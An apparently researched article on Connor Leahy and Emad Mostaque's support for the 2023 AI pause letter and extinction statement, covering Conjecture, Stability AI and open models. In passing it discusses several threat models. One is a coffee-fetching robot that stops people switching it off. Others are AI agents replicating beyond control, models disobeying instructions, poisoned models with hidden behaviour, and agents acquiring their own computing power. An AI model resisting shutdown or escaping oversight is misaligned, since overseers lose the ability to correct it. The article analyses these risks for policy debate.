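# Connor Leahy, Emad Mostaque and the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development

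## What the pause letter and the extinction statement asked for

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), or the pause letter, called on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4 was then the newest language model from OpenAI, a San Francisco company. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter. Its signatories included the heads of two London AI companies, Connor Leahy of Conjecture and Emad Mostaque of Stability AI. Two months later, both men also signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, or the extinction statement, a single sentence on the danger that AI could wipe out humanity.

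Leahy, a German-American AI researcher, co-founded the research group EleutherAI in 2020 and helped it build some of the earliest openly released large language models. In March 2023 he was chief executive of Conjecture, which he had co-founded a year earlier to work on alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers intend. Mostaque, a British-Bangladeshi former hedge fund manager, co-founded Stability AI in late 2020 and was its chief executive in March 2023. The company had supplied computing power for Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in August 2022 as an open model, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify its trained parameters.

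Systems like GPT-4 learn from enormous quantities of text, images and video, mostly from the internet, and can then do many tasks they weren't specifically trained for. Versions of them powered ChatGPT, Microsoft's Bing chat and Google's Bard, and their skill at coding or drafting legal documents had made many people afraid for their jobs, as Kahn (2023) reported in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*. Frontier models are about as capable as the best in existence at the time. Many of the companies that built them aimed to create artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Akhil (2023) complained in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter* that these companies were pursuing AGI while cutting their ethics and safety staff. Some researchers expected AGI to be followed by superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people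 across most intellectual work, and doubted that anyone could control it.

### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute dates the letter 22 March 2023. Someone shared the text on social media before the institute was ready to publish it widely, and by 29 March, when Kahn reported on it, more than 1,100 people had signed. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that its staff wrote the letter in consultation with the heads of several AI nonprofits and with experts such as computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The other signatories took no part in the drafting and learned of the letter only when the institute asked them to sign. Its wording is therefore poor evidence of how Leahy or Mostaque would have put the matter. The institute also accepted that some signatories disagreed with parts of the letter.

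The signatories of the pause letter said that AI companies were in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that nobody, including their makers, could understand, predict or reliably control. They asked whether people should let machines flood their information channels with propaganda, and whether people should automate away all jobs, develop nonhuman minds that might replace humanity, and risk losing control of civilisation. They held that "unelected tech leaders" must not decide these questions. OpenAI had recently written that at some point it might be important to have independent review before training future systems, and to limit how fast the computing power used for new models grew. The signatories replied that this point had arrived.

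Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, objected that propaganda and lost jobs are a different problem from the loss of human control and need different remedies. He was confident that the letter's mixing of the two was deliberate, because a pause in training was the only readily available step that would help prepare for dealing with either. Because of this mixing, a person could also sign because they worried only about misinformation, so a signature does not by itself show that the signatory feared extinction.

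The requested pause applied to training, the computation in which a model acquires its abilities, which for the largest models takes thousands of specialised chips running for months. It did not cover the use of models. In its FAQ the institute denied that it wanted to stop all AI research and development or withdraw systems already on the market. The letter's signatories wanted researchers to turn to making existing systems safer, more accurate, easier to interpret and better aligned. The letter did not forbid companies to release models they had already trained, whether as paid services or as open models, though one of its governance measures was a system to "track model leaks".

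Mowshowitz concluded that a pause would have little direct effect. Companies could keep collecting data, refining GPT-4 and connecting it to other software, so a successor trained six months late would benefit from almost six months of additional progress. He supported the letter anyway because he thought a pause would provide practice in cooperation.

The letter does not define "more powerful than GPT-4", as Kahn pointed out. The Future of Life Institute answered that the total computation used in a training run is a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could apply to all runs above some threshold. Its policy brief, *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), includes an estimate by Ben Cottier of the research group Epoch that training GPT-4 took about 700% more computation than training the next closest model, Google's Minerva, or roughly eight times as much. OpenAI had published no official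 figure. If the estimate was right, and if GPT-4's own computation marked the limit, a developer at Minerva's level could have increased its computation several times over without breaking the pause. The institute therefore said the request would affect a "very small pool of actors".

The pause was also to be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors". The institute wanted all of them to take part because it believed that the leading companies would like to pause but feared falling behind, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve the competitive pressure. The letter gave no method of verification, but the policy brief, published on 12 April, did. Computing power is easier to monitor than talent, data or algorithms, because it can be measured and only a few suppliers make the most advanced chips. The institute therefore wanted governments to monitor the use of computing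 power in data centres, and to regulate chips so that their built-in software could alert regulators to unauthorised large training runs. None of this existed as a working system in the spring of 2023, so a pause that began immediately would have had to rely largely on the companies' word.

The letter called on governments to "step in and institute a moratorium" if the companies could not agree on a pause quickly. It gave no deadline for this and named no government. Signatories were therefore endorsing state compulsion as a fallback, even if they wanted only voluntary restraint.

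During the pause, AI companies and independent experts were to develop shared safety protocols, with outside experts auditing and overseeing them. The standard was high. Systems that followed the protocols were to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". In the same months developers were to work with policymakers on a longer programme:

- regulators dedicated to AI
- tracking of highly capable systems and of large stocks of computing power
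- watermarks and other means of telling real material from synthetic
- auditing and certification
- legal liability for harm that AI causes
- public money for technical safety research
- institutions to cope with economic and political disruption

The institute conceded that the work "will undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". The letter asked for a pause of "at least" six months, which made that period a minimum, and the institute's policy brief said companies should hold off until they had protocols that ensured safety beyond a reasonable doubt. Someone who thought six months far too short could therefore sign the letter and still argue for a longer halt. Mowshowitz's biggest worry about the letter was that its burden of proof came close to a ban in practice. He would have preferred its backers to argue openly for a full halt if they wanted one.

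People who thought a six-month pause was too short disagreed about whether to sign the letter. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies alignment, was glad that others were signing but refused to sign himself because he thought the letter asked for far too little. Nate Soares, the institute's executive director, agreed that it did not go far enough but signed it as a step in the right direction. Leahy, who also thought six months was too short, signed while saying that he did not agree with everything in the letter.

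The Future of Life Institute treated the pause as lasting six months rather than as open-ended. Its FAQ describes the request as a pause "for 6 months", without "at least", and its September press release, *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), counts exactly six months from 22 March to 22 September. When critics asked whether other countries would use the pause to catch up, the institute replied that six months was not long enough for that. This reply works for a fixed pause but is much weaker for one that lasts until auditors are satisfied, which is what anyone who found six months too short was hoping for.

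### The extinction statement

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released its statement on 30 May 2023. Its signatories declared that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The full sentence is 22 words long and contains no threshold, time period or instruction to companies or governments.

The Center left these out on purpose. Dan Hendrycks, its director, told Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, that a menu of 30 possible interventions would have diluted the message. He wanted to unite experts who shared a general worry about powerful AI but might disagree about particular risks or how to address them. He also hoped to correct the belief that only a handful of people in the field had such fears, which he said many voiced in private.

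As a result, the extinction statement drew different signatories. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed by the day of release, including the chief executives of three leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. None of the three is on the institute's list of prominent signatories to the pause letter, which, as Roose noted, had drawn few signatures from the leading companies. Their position was consistent, because a chief executive could hold that the risk of extinction deserves the world's attention and still train the next model, but nobody could observe the pause letter while training a system more powerful than GPT-4. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a critic of the AI industry, had signed the pause letter, but The Decoder found his name missing from the extinction statement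 when it came out.

The Future of Life Institute did not help draft the new statement but endorsed it the same day. Its *FLI on "A Statement on AI Risk" and Next Steps* (2023) proposed further measures, including international agreements, licences for the most powerful systems and, again, a pause. It also recommended banning open-source publication of the most powerful systems unless their developers met particularly rigorous safety and ethics requirements. The proposed ban was directly relevant to Mostaque's business, but neither of the texts he signed includes it, so his signatures do not commit him to it.

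### Who signed what

Leahy and Mostaque each signed both documents. The Future of Life Institute made a copy of the pause letter on 5 May 2023, when the letter had 27,565 signatures. The copy lists Mostaque seventh and Leahy eleventh among the prominent signatories, with their posts at Stability AI and Conjecture. The signature count on the institute's website later reached 31,810.

Names on that list need some checking, because pranksters added false signatures before the institute tightened its procedure. The institute said at the end of March that all the names at the top of the list were genuine, and there is further evidence that Leahy and Mostaque signed. Leahy commented publicly on having signed. Mostaque, quoted in the institute's April brief, said he wanted a pause because the people building these systems had themselves said the systems might threaten humanity's existence, and had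 "no plan to totally mitigate these risks".

Both Mostaque and Leahy appear on the Center for AI Safety's list of signatories to the extinction statement. Mostaque is near the top as chief executive of Stability AI, directly after Mustafa Suleyman of Inflection AI. Leahy is much further down as chief executive of Conjecture, next to its chief operating officer, Chris Scammell, and its head of strategy, Andrea Miotti. An Internet Archive copy of the page from 31 May 2023, one day after the statement's release, already has both names. The Center confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The Decoder singled out Leahy in its report on the release, and readers who relied on such coverage could easily have missed that Mostaque had also signed.

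## Connor Leahy's case that six months was too little

Leahy believed that AI companies were making their systems more capable without learning how those systems worked. He thought a halt in training would help only if it lasted until somebody understood them. In February 2024, almost five months after the proposed pause would have ended, he still thought that nobody knew how to align an AGI. He made this case piecemeal in interviews and company papers, after several years of building language models.

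### From EleutherAI to Conjecture

In 2019 Leahy was a student at the Technical University of Munich. He took GPT-2, a new language model from OpenAI, to a hackathon on his laptop and ran it for four friends. It could barely string sentences together, but he saw in it "a spark of generality", he recalled in a January 2024 interview with TIME, *To Stop AI Killing Us All, First Regulate Deepfakes*. OpenAI was then holding back the largest version, so he tried to train a similar model in his dormitory room. He later told CEO Interviews that he had wanted to understand the model so he could work on making it safer.

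In July 2020 Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded EleutherAI as a group of volunteers on the chat platform Discord. They set out to reproduce OpenAI's GPT-3, which was not available for download. An open equivalent would let researchers outside the large companies study such models too. In December 2020 the group published the Pile, a large collection of text for training. It then released GPT-Neo in March 2021, with up to 2.7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), GPT-J in June 2021, with 6 billion, and GPT-NeoX-20B in February 2022, with 20 billion. GPT-3 had 175 billion, almost nine times as many as the largest of these. Safety researchers experimented on the group's models, and many start-ups built products on them.

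Stability AI supplied much of EleutherAI's computing power and employed some of its key staff. It was also among EleutherAI's funders when the group became a nonprofit in early 2023, according to The Decoder's *EleutherAI went from Discord coders to a truly open AI research organization*. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* still listed it as a backer in February 2025. Mostaque had recruited much of his first team from EleutherAI's Discord server. He said in February 2023 that EleutherAI had "basically split into two", with the capabilities researchers at Stability AI and the alignment researchers at Conjecture. Leahy no longer led EleutherAI by then, but he and Mostaque both sat on its board in mid-2023.

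Leahy, Black and Gabriel Alfour founded Conjecture as a for-profit company in March 2022 and raised roughly $10 million that year, mostly from commercial investors. Its backers included Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub; Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe; the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy; and Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In its founding announcement, *We Are Conjecture, A New Alignment Research Startup*, Conjecture (2022) argued that a company with products on the market could raise money quickly and still leave its researchers free. In the comments under the announcement on the forum LessWrong, the company said that the founders held a supermajority of the votes and full control of the board, and hoped to keep both indefinitely. This meant that investors could not force the company to join the race for more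 powerful models, but also that nobody outside the founding group could hold it to its promises. In early 2023 Conjecture released its first consumer product, a transcription service called Verbalize.

Much of Conjecture's early research was on interpretability, which means working out what happens inside a trained model. The company planned to find and edit individual facts in a language model, and to train one model to label the internal parts of another in ordinary words. Its researchers also proposed thinking of GPT-like models as simulators, which can continue many kinds of text in many voices, rather than as agents pursuing goals. Conjecture wanted to do this work on state-of-the-art models without advancing their capabilities.

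Conjecture kept its findings private by default and reviewed anything it did publish for "infohazards", meaning information that could do harm if it spread. This was a large change for Leahy, whose previous group had given away whole trained models. He reasoned that a discovery about how models work might also help a competitor build a stronger one. The policy also made it hard for outsiders to judge whether the company's main safety proposal could work, a complaint made in an anonymous 2023 critique.

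### Cognitive emulation

That proposal came out on 25 February 2023, less than a month before the date on the pause letter. Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) called for AI that would play chess well only by reasoning about the game as a good human player does. The company wanted to reproduce the steps of human reasoning, not simulate neurons, so that people could follow the steps and know roughly where the system's abilities ended. Any mixture of neural networks and ordinary code could carry out the steps.

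A developer would begin with a task that people already know how to do and divide it into small pieces of reasoning. The developer would then build a component for each piece, using a language model only where ordinary software could not do the job. Conjecture called any computation that nobody understands "Magic", and it wanted developers to use as little of it as possible and to mark each use. It compared this to Rust, a programming language in which programmers must label code as unsafe if it falls outside the language's usual guarantees. Finally, the developer would join the components into a larger system whose intermediate steps a person could read and correct.

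If this worked, the developer could predict what the system would be able to do before running it, because each component would do a known job at a human level. Conjecture offered a test for whether someone had built such a system. Replacing the people in any organisation with cognitive emulations should not drastically change how the organisation behaves. Laws and company procedures assume human abilities and human kinds of mistake, so they would continue to work.

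The method needs very reliable components, because a chain of ten steps that each succeed 95% of the time, with independent errors, succeeds only about 60% of the time. In *2 Years*, Leahy (2024) therefore promised components with "perfect accuracy". He wrote that a finished system might produce worse poetry than GPT-4 but would carry out ten simple tasks in order every time. He thought businesses wanted this reliability anyway, and said the company was already working with its first enterprise customers.

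Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) also ruled out autonomous agents and the unlimited scaling of models. The company hoped to trade the danger of a system that pursues the wrong ends for the more familiar danger of a person who misuses a tool. It accepted that a malicious or careless user could still do great damage, and that this was a slower way to reach AGI. Leahy described the work as a solution to the problem of control, which is getting a system to do only what someone tells it. He considered this far easier than giving a system the right aims. The work was therefore not meant to solve alignment, though Conjecture hoped that people could use the resulting systems to speed up alignment research.

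A system built from human-level components could still exceed human ability. A thousand copies of a competent programmer, working without rest at a hundred times human speed, could do things that no programmer can, so a developer would have to limit the components' speed, number and access as well as their skill. Leahy and Alfour (2024), in *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*, also conceded that a developer who builds components from an existing language model cannot know everything already in it, and that working backwards to find out "seems hopeless". They suggested first training "empty" language models on patterns without facts, then adding facts one by one and checking what the model learned from each. They called this speculative and said the company couldn't afford to develop a true version.

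The same roadmap describes what Conjecture had built by December 2024. Tactics was a platform for writing and running small programs that call on language models. CTAC was a programming language for combining those programs, which Leahy and Alfour described as "an early proof of concept". They divided the remaining work into five phases and put cognitive emulation last, though they had already done some work on it. They took some encouragement from Voyager, a research system in which GPT-4 learned to play Minecraft by writing short programs that it could reuse. People could read these programs, but Voyager's library soon filled with clumsy near-duplicates, such as a second version of a program for mining exactly five pieces of coal. Conjecture had not yet shown a general-purpose system with the predictable limits promised in the 2023 proposal.

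### Why a short pause would buy too little

Leahy's case for a longer halt begins with the gap between what AI models can do and how well their developers understand them. In most branches of engineering, a design pushed far beyond what its makers understand soon breaks. Leahy and Alfour argued that machine learning lacks this check, because a company can make a model more capable by putting more data through its chips, without understanding it any better. They compared the result to the code of Oracle's database, which a former employee had described as millions of lines that no one fully understands. Oracle's engineers can at least test small parts of the code separately, but a neural network has no parts that developers can separate in this way, and fixing one failure often causes another that they did not foresee. Conjecture had pointed out in 2023 that users of GPT-3 were still discovering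 new abilities long after its release. Developers therefore cannot tell beforehand whether the next model will be dangerous.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual method of making models behave, did not reassure Leahy. In this method, people rate a model's answers, and further training makes the highly rated kinds of answer more likely. When Microsoft's Bing chat threatened some of its users in February 2023, Leahy told TIME that such training put "a nice little mask" on a system that was still alien underneath. The metaphor is a little misleading, since the training alters the same parameters that produce all the model's other behaviour. But the raters see only the model's answers, so they cannot tell whether it has become harmless or behaves well only in situations like those in its training.

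Leahy also argued that people could lose control of AI. On the podcast Clearer Thinking in June 2023, he described a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. If someone reaches for its off switch, the robot stops them, because it can't fetch coffee once it is off. It doesn't need consciousness or a will to live to do this. In TIME, he also warned of competition from AI. If companies mass-produce systems that are better than people at science, politics, business and manipulation, and nobody knows how to control them, people will lose control of events. He thought society might have one, two or five years before there was no going back, but did not think it had ten.

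A six-month pause would have lengthened a five-year period by a tenth. It would have stopped the most powerful training runs, but it could not ensure that anyone used the time to learn how to control the next model. Conjecture's history suggests that such learning is slow. By Leahy's account, the first ideas behind cognitive emulation took shape in late summer 2022, and the company was not certain of this direction until early 2024, about a year and a half later. Ten months after that, its programming language was still a proof of concept. Leahy acknowledged that most of what the company had tried by then had not worked.

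The weakest part of the argument is the step from ignorance to loss of control. People safely use many things they do not understand; doctors gave patients aspirin for some seventy years before anyone discovered how it worked. The coffee robot behaves as it does because it pursues a single goal and can recognize that being switched off would stop it from reaching that goal. A language model may not resemble the robot, and Conjecture's own early research treated GPT-like models as simulators with no settled goal. Leahy knew the example was abstract, and in the same interview he brought up AutoGPT and ChaosGPT, programs that ran a GPT model in a loop to pursue whatever goal a user gave them. The user of ChaosGPT had asked it to destroy humanity. These programs showed that people will readily give a model goals, including bad ones, even if training does not give it any.

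However, they achieved very little, and whatever its goals, a system can't take control from people unless it can defeat their efforts to stop it. In September 2026, Leahy said that AI models had been "doing things they were told not to do". Such disobedience is good evidence for his claim that developers cannot reliably control their systems, but weaker evidence that people could not regain control afterwards. His policy doesn't require certainty about this, because a modest chance of an irreversible disaster could justify a long delay. But the size of that chance then matters a great deal, and his argument includes no way to estimate it.

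TIME asked him about the objection that slowing AI would hold back medicine, science and economic growth. He answered that car makers had once resisted seat belts in a similar way, and that going faster does not help a driver who is heading for a wall. The seat-belt comparison fits a halt less well than it fits safety rules that let the industry keep running. The driver comparison works only if AI development is heading for disaster, which his opponents dispute.

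Conjecture's slow progress also counts against any other fixed period, because a pause of 18 months or two years might have ended without a method of control. Leahy's reasoning therefore supports a halt until someone can show that the next system is safe, and a permanent halt if no one ever can.

### From a cap on computing power to a ban on superintelligence

In October 2023, a month after the six months had run out, Leahy told the Guardian that the British government's coming AI Safety Summit risked achieving very little. He feared it would not deal with systems more capable than people. If nobody controlled such systems, he said, "the future belongs to them, not us". He spoke at the summit the following month. He also worked to persuade governments to pause AGI development with ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the risk of extinction from superintelligence.

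In January 2024, Leahy gave TIME a more detailed proposal for an internationally binding agreement that nobody would build computers above a certain size or run AI experiments that used more than a certain amount of computing power, "at least for some time period". The pause letter had asked companies to stop voluntarily and governments to step in if they didn't, whereas Leahy's limit would have been law from the start and would have covered computers as well as training runs. Like the Future of Life Institute, he thought a limit on computing power was practical because computing power is easy to measure and the limit would affect few companies. He added that all of those companies were in law-abiding Western countries and that Microsoft would comply with such a law. The cap was a first step, meant to allow time for lasting technical and political solutions. It would also have had to be lowered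 regularly, since better training methods let developers reach the same capability with less computing power.

His other proposal that month was about deepfakes, realistic fake images and recordings made with AI. He was on his way to a panel on them at the World Economic Forum in Davos. He wanted anyone who develops, distributes or hosts a system capable of making deepfakes to be liable for the harm, as well as its users. Courts would not need to catch every offender, because even a moderate risk of punishment would change what developers released. Leahy picked deepfakes partly because nearly everyone disapproves of them, and he hoped that politicians who learned to regulate the whole chain of suppliers for deepfakes could do the same for AGI. The rule would also have threatened companies that released image generators as open models, as Mostaque's did.

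Over the next two years he put more of his effort into public argument. He helped to produce *The Compendium*, an online account of the risks from AGI, and gave evidence to the ethics committee of the Canadian House of Commons. He also discussed the motives of the companies pursuing AGI and the need for a science of intelligence in the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Connor Leahy on Why Humanity Risks Extinction from AGI*. In their December 2024 roadmap, Leahy and Alfour wrote that their whole plan assumed people would choose not to go straight to superintelligence. They referred readers to *A Narrow Path*, a separate policy document, for how to bring that about.

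In March 2026 Leahy announced in his essay *Conjecture: A Retrospective* that the company was winding down and that he was joining the nonprofit ControlAI, which he had previously advised, as its US director. The assumption in the roadmap helps explain the move. A slower and safer way of building AI is of limited use if competitors are free to build superintelligence first, and Conjecture could not restrain them by writing better software. According to *Connor Leahy*, a profile on ControlAI's website, he is US Executive Director and has briefed the governments of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and Singapore, among others, on the risk of extinction and ways to address it.

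By 2026 Leahy wanted to prevent superintelligence everywhere, telling CEO Interviews that once it exists it is already too late. This is compatible with his earlier research, since cognitive emulation was meant to stay within human limits, but it drops the idea of waiting for auditors to approve the next system. It is also harder to enforce than the cap he supported in 2024, which he could argue would work because it had to bind only a handful of Western companies. A ban that must stop "anyone anywhere in the world" has to reach every government and developer with enough computing power, and Leahy said in the same interview that there was currently no way to do this.

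## Emad Mostaque's qualified support for a pause

Mostaque came to share Leahy's doubt that anyone could currently enforce a worldwide halt. Leahy responded by campaigning for governments to agree on one, while Mostaque, who had signed the pause letter with reservations, decided that it was too late for a pause and kept building AI for anyone to download. By 2026 Mostaque thought AI had a 50% chance of wiping out humanity, and said that if he had a button to stop all frontier training forever, he would press it.

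### Stability AI and Stable Diffusion

Stable Diffusion grew out of research at LMU Munich and Heidelberg University, where Robin Rombach and Andreas Blattmann led work on latent diffusion. During training, a program adds random noise to pictures and the model learns to remove it. To make a new picture, the model starts with pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by a written description. The researchers had the model work on compressed versions of the pictures, which saved so much computation that the finished model could run on a good home computer.

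Stability AI's main contribution to the first version of Stable Diffusion was computing power. In a late 2024 episode of The Cognitive Revolution, *Emad Mostaque on the Intelligent Internet and Universal Basic AI*, Mostaque said the training took about 250,000 hours on Nvidia's A100 chips. He also said that Rombach's team had trained the model before joining his company. Forbes reported in June 2023 that he had exaggerated his role in developing it.

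Stability AI was growing quickly when its chief executive asked the industry to slow down. After the release in August 2022, investors put about $100 million into the company at a valuation of $1 billion. Mollman (2023) reported in *A.I. 'controls humanity' in the worst-case scenario but will probably just find* that by May 2023 it was trying to raise more at $4 billion and had just released a tool that turned text into animation. Getty Images was suing the company over the pictures in its training data.

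### Why Mostaque signed

When the letter came out, Mostaque explained on Twitter why he had signed it. Semafor reported that he did not agree with everything in it but thought the speed of the race was "not safe for something the creators consider as potentially an existential risk". He added, "Time to take a breath, coordinate and carry on."

This argument takes its premise from the AI companies. If the people building a technology think it might end humanity, they should not race to build it. Mostaque therefore didn't need his own estimate of the risk. Leahy argued from how little developers understood their models, which outsiders can partly check. Mostaque's argument would be much weaker if the companies had exaggerated the danger or changed their minds about it. His last two words show that he expected training to resume, so he was asking for much less than Leahy.

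Mostaque limited his support but did not withdraw it that spring. On 6 April he discussed the letter with the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis in an episode of Moonshots with Peter Diamandis called *Halting AI Training is Hyper-Critical For Our Security* (2023). The title may be Diamandis's wording. At the end of May Mostaque signed the extinction statement.

Between the two, he described his fears to the BBC. He asked what would happen if uncontrollable agents more capable than people spread across the internet. In the worst case, he said, a million copies might replicate and AI "basically controls humanity". He didn't expect this. He personally believed AI would find people "a bit boring" and leave, as the AI does in the film *Her*, but he said he could be wrong and wanted the public to discuss it. He thus supported a pause to guard against an outcome he considered possible but unlikely.

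In late 2024 Mostaque told The Cognitive Revolution that he had signed the letter because "there needs to be more discussion about this". That is a weaker reason than the one he gave at the time, since people can discuss a danger without anyone stopping work. The March 2023 posts are better evidence of what he wanted then, including coordination between the companies.

He also said he thought he was the only AI chief executive to have signed, and he repeated this in 2026. He was wrong, because Leahy, the chief executive of Conjecture, had also signed. Fortune (2023) named Leahy right after him in its report of 30 March.

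### Did the pause apply to Stability AI's own models?

On 19 April 2023, three weeks after the letter became public, Stability AI released its first StableLM language models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4, but the larger StableLM model was one twenty-fifth the size of GPT-3, from 2020.

The Future of Life Institute proposed setting the threshold by training computation, and the gap was even wider by that measure. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of a word, in the training text. Stability AI's new dataset had 1.5 trillion tokens, so one full pass through it would have taken the larger model about 6 × 7 billion × 1.5 trillion operations, or roughly 6 × 10²².

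The same rule gives an approximate figure for GPT-4. Epoch's estimate implies that GPT-4 took eight times as much computation as Minerva, which Google made by further training PaLM on a much smaller set of mathematical and scientific text. PaLM had 540 billion parameters and was trained on about 780 billion tokens, which makes roughly 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, and the further training added little. GPT-4's training would therefore have taken about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, some 300 times as many as StableLM's, so even a large error in the estimate would not bring StableLM near the threshold.

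It was also far behind in ability. GPT-4 answered about 86% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The larger StableLM model scored close to the 25% expected from guessing.

Stability AI could therefore have observed the pause without delaying these models or its image generators. The pause would have hindered the company only if it had planned to overtake GPT-4 within six months. Mostaque recalled on The Cognitive Revolution that the company had debated in 2023 whether it was trying to build AGI and compete with OpenAI and Google DeepMind. He had seen no business model for training much larger language models, so the company probably had no such plan.

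### The argument over open models

One reason Mostaque gave for releasing models openly was that outsiders can criticise a company that works in the open when it does something wrong. "I think there shouldn't have to be a need for trust," he told the BBC. He also cited access, telling Sifted that everyone in India, Thailand and other countries would use generative AI within ten years, and would most likely use Stability AI's models rather than the "gated" ones of private companies.

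His third reason, the concentration of power, became more prominent over time. In July 2026, on The Beyond Tomorrow Podcast's *AI Will END Democracy, And We Aren't Going To Stop it*, he called Anthropic and OpenAI a duopoly at the frontier. He cited Anthropic's model Fable, which had been unavailable for 18 days, by his account at the US government's behest. He asked what would happen if a company cut someone off because it disliked their opinions, or if governments began to require a licence to use the best models. A downloaded copy avoids this problem for anyone who can afford the chips to run it.

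Mostaque's scrutiny argument supports less openness than he wanted. He complained in 2024 that the most downloaded models, such as Alibaba's Qwen, came without their training data, so outsiders couldn't know what was in them or whether someone had poisoned them with hidden behaviour that no test would detect. With Stable Diffusion, by contrast, people had looked through the public dataset and found objectionable material. But a company could let outsiders inspect its training data without letting everyone download the model. Researchers do benefit from having the model itself. Chinmay Hegde of New York University, quoted in NYU Tandon's *Stability AI CEO steps down 'to fix concentration of power in AI'*, said that a diverse range of open models was important for work on copyright, bias and other harms. That supports giving researchers access, but only the arguments about general access and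 power require giving it to everyone.

The main objection to open models is that nobody can recall them once a company has published their parameters. A company that sells access to a model on its own servers can block a user or switch the model off. Users of an open model can also remove its safeguards. Anyone running Stable Diffusion at home, for example, could switch off its filter for sexual images. Leahy's proposed liability for deepfakes would have made Stability AI legally responsible for what strangers did with copies it no longer controlled. Mostaque thought liability rules would not work, because countries and companies could not risk becoming less competitive.

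Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who studies AI safety, raised the objection with Mostaque in a 2026 debate, Into the Impossible's *Roman Yampolskiy vs Emad Mostaque*. He accepted that ordinary software, such as a printer driver, improves when many people examine it. But he argued that if a system is an agent that nobody understands or controls, "sharing it widely makes it less safe for all of us". He asked how someone who gave humanity even odds of survival could want to hand such a system to every psychopath.

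Mostaque said he agreed, "but then on the flip side, it's coming anyway". If other developers will soon release equally capable models, one company's restraint achieves little, and defenders need good models too. He cited the recent attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. He said Hugging Face defended itself with GLM, an open Chinese model, because the leading companies had restricted what their own models would do in cybersecurity.

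The Hugging Face case is good evidence that blanket restrictions can hurt defenders. It is weaker evidence for releasing everything, because the companies could have given trusted defenders special access instead, and attackers can also download GLM. Even if open release is inevitable, its timing matters, because a developer that publishes a dangerous capability a year before anyone else gives attackers an extra year to use it.

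Mostaque gave a better reply in 2024, when he proposed building open models with less knowledge. He argued that a medical model needs only what a doctor learns between kindergarten and medical school, and that a developer who does not want a model to contain knowledge of biological weapons should leave them out of the training data. This deals with the danger before release, while the developer still has control. Nathan Labenz, the host of The Cognitive Revolution, asked whether a model that reasons well might infer the missing information. Mostaque conceded that a strong enough model, given the relevant documents, could work out "just about anything", but he doubted that many people would supply them.

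Although Mostaque favoured openness, he accepted that some models are too dangerous to publish, but disagreed with his critics about which ones. He said Stability AI had built an advanced speech model and not released it, because an AI that can copy a loved one's voice could manipulate people who had no defence against it. He wanted heavy regulation of such systems.

### His resignation from Stability AI

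Mostaque resigned as chief executive of Stability AI and left its board in March 2024. VentureBeat reported that the company said he was leaving to pursue decentralised AI. Mostaque said in a statement that it was "now time to ensure AI remains open and decentralised". On 23 March, in a post quoted by DailyAI, he wrote: "Not going to beat centralized AI with more centralized AI." Jim O'Shaughnessy, the chairman, thanked him in the company's announcement for his commitment to the open-source movement.

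In *Stability AI's Emad Mostaque is out following an investor mutiny and staff* (2024), Metz and Bergen wrote that Mostaque left Stability AI after he had quarreled with investors and senior staff had departed in waves. Coatue Management, one of the company's largest investors, had called on him to step down, and the company had explored a sale. Several of its leading researchers, including Rombach, resigned in the same week as Mostaque.

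Much of the pressure came from the company's finances. Fortune (2023) reported that it was spending roughly $8 million a month on bills and payroll around the time Coatue sent its letter in late October. Its revenue in August had been $1.2 million. In a post he later deleted, Mostaque said the company was on track for $3 million in November, which would have covered less than half of that spending.

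The two accounts are compatible. Mostaque had argued for open AI since at least 2022, and his next project was decentralised, so the reason he gave was probably sincere. But his beliefs do not explain why he left when he did, five months after a major investor told him to go and while his best-known researchers were leaving.

### Intelligent Internet and *The Last Economy*

His next company, Intelligent Internet, aims to provide what he calls universal basic AI, meaning free or cheap assistance that people control themselves. The plan has three layers. Large national or international computing centres would maintain shared bodies of knowledge and train the main models. Smaller centres would adapt these models to fields such as medicine or education. Personal assistants would run on people's own devices. Mostaque planned to pay for the system with a cryptocurrency that rewards people for supplying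 computing power to useful projects.

He explained the economic reasoning in his 2025 book *The Last Economy*. Once AI and robots can do most work, their owners can earn more without employing anyone, and everyone else loses income and bargaining power. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *The Machines Are Taking Our Jobs*, he proposed collectively owned AI infrastructure to prevent this "digital feudalism". By July 2026 he had a specific proposal for Britain, a national AI utility with a nominal value of £1, and was exploring giving 1% of its equity each year to children born in the country.

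Shared ownership would spread the income from AI, but it would not by itself make a powerful system controllable. Decentralisation could make control harder. Mostaque said in 2024 that if AI escaped human control, he worried less about the large laboratories than about decentralised systems, because those could spread very quickly. He mentioned an agent that could already obtain its own computing power. He hoped that better data and common standards would keep his own network safe.

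### From "too late" to a button he would press

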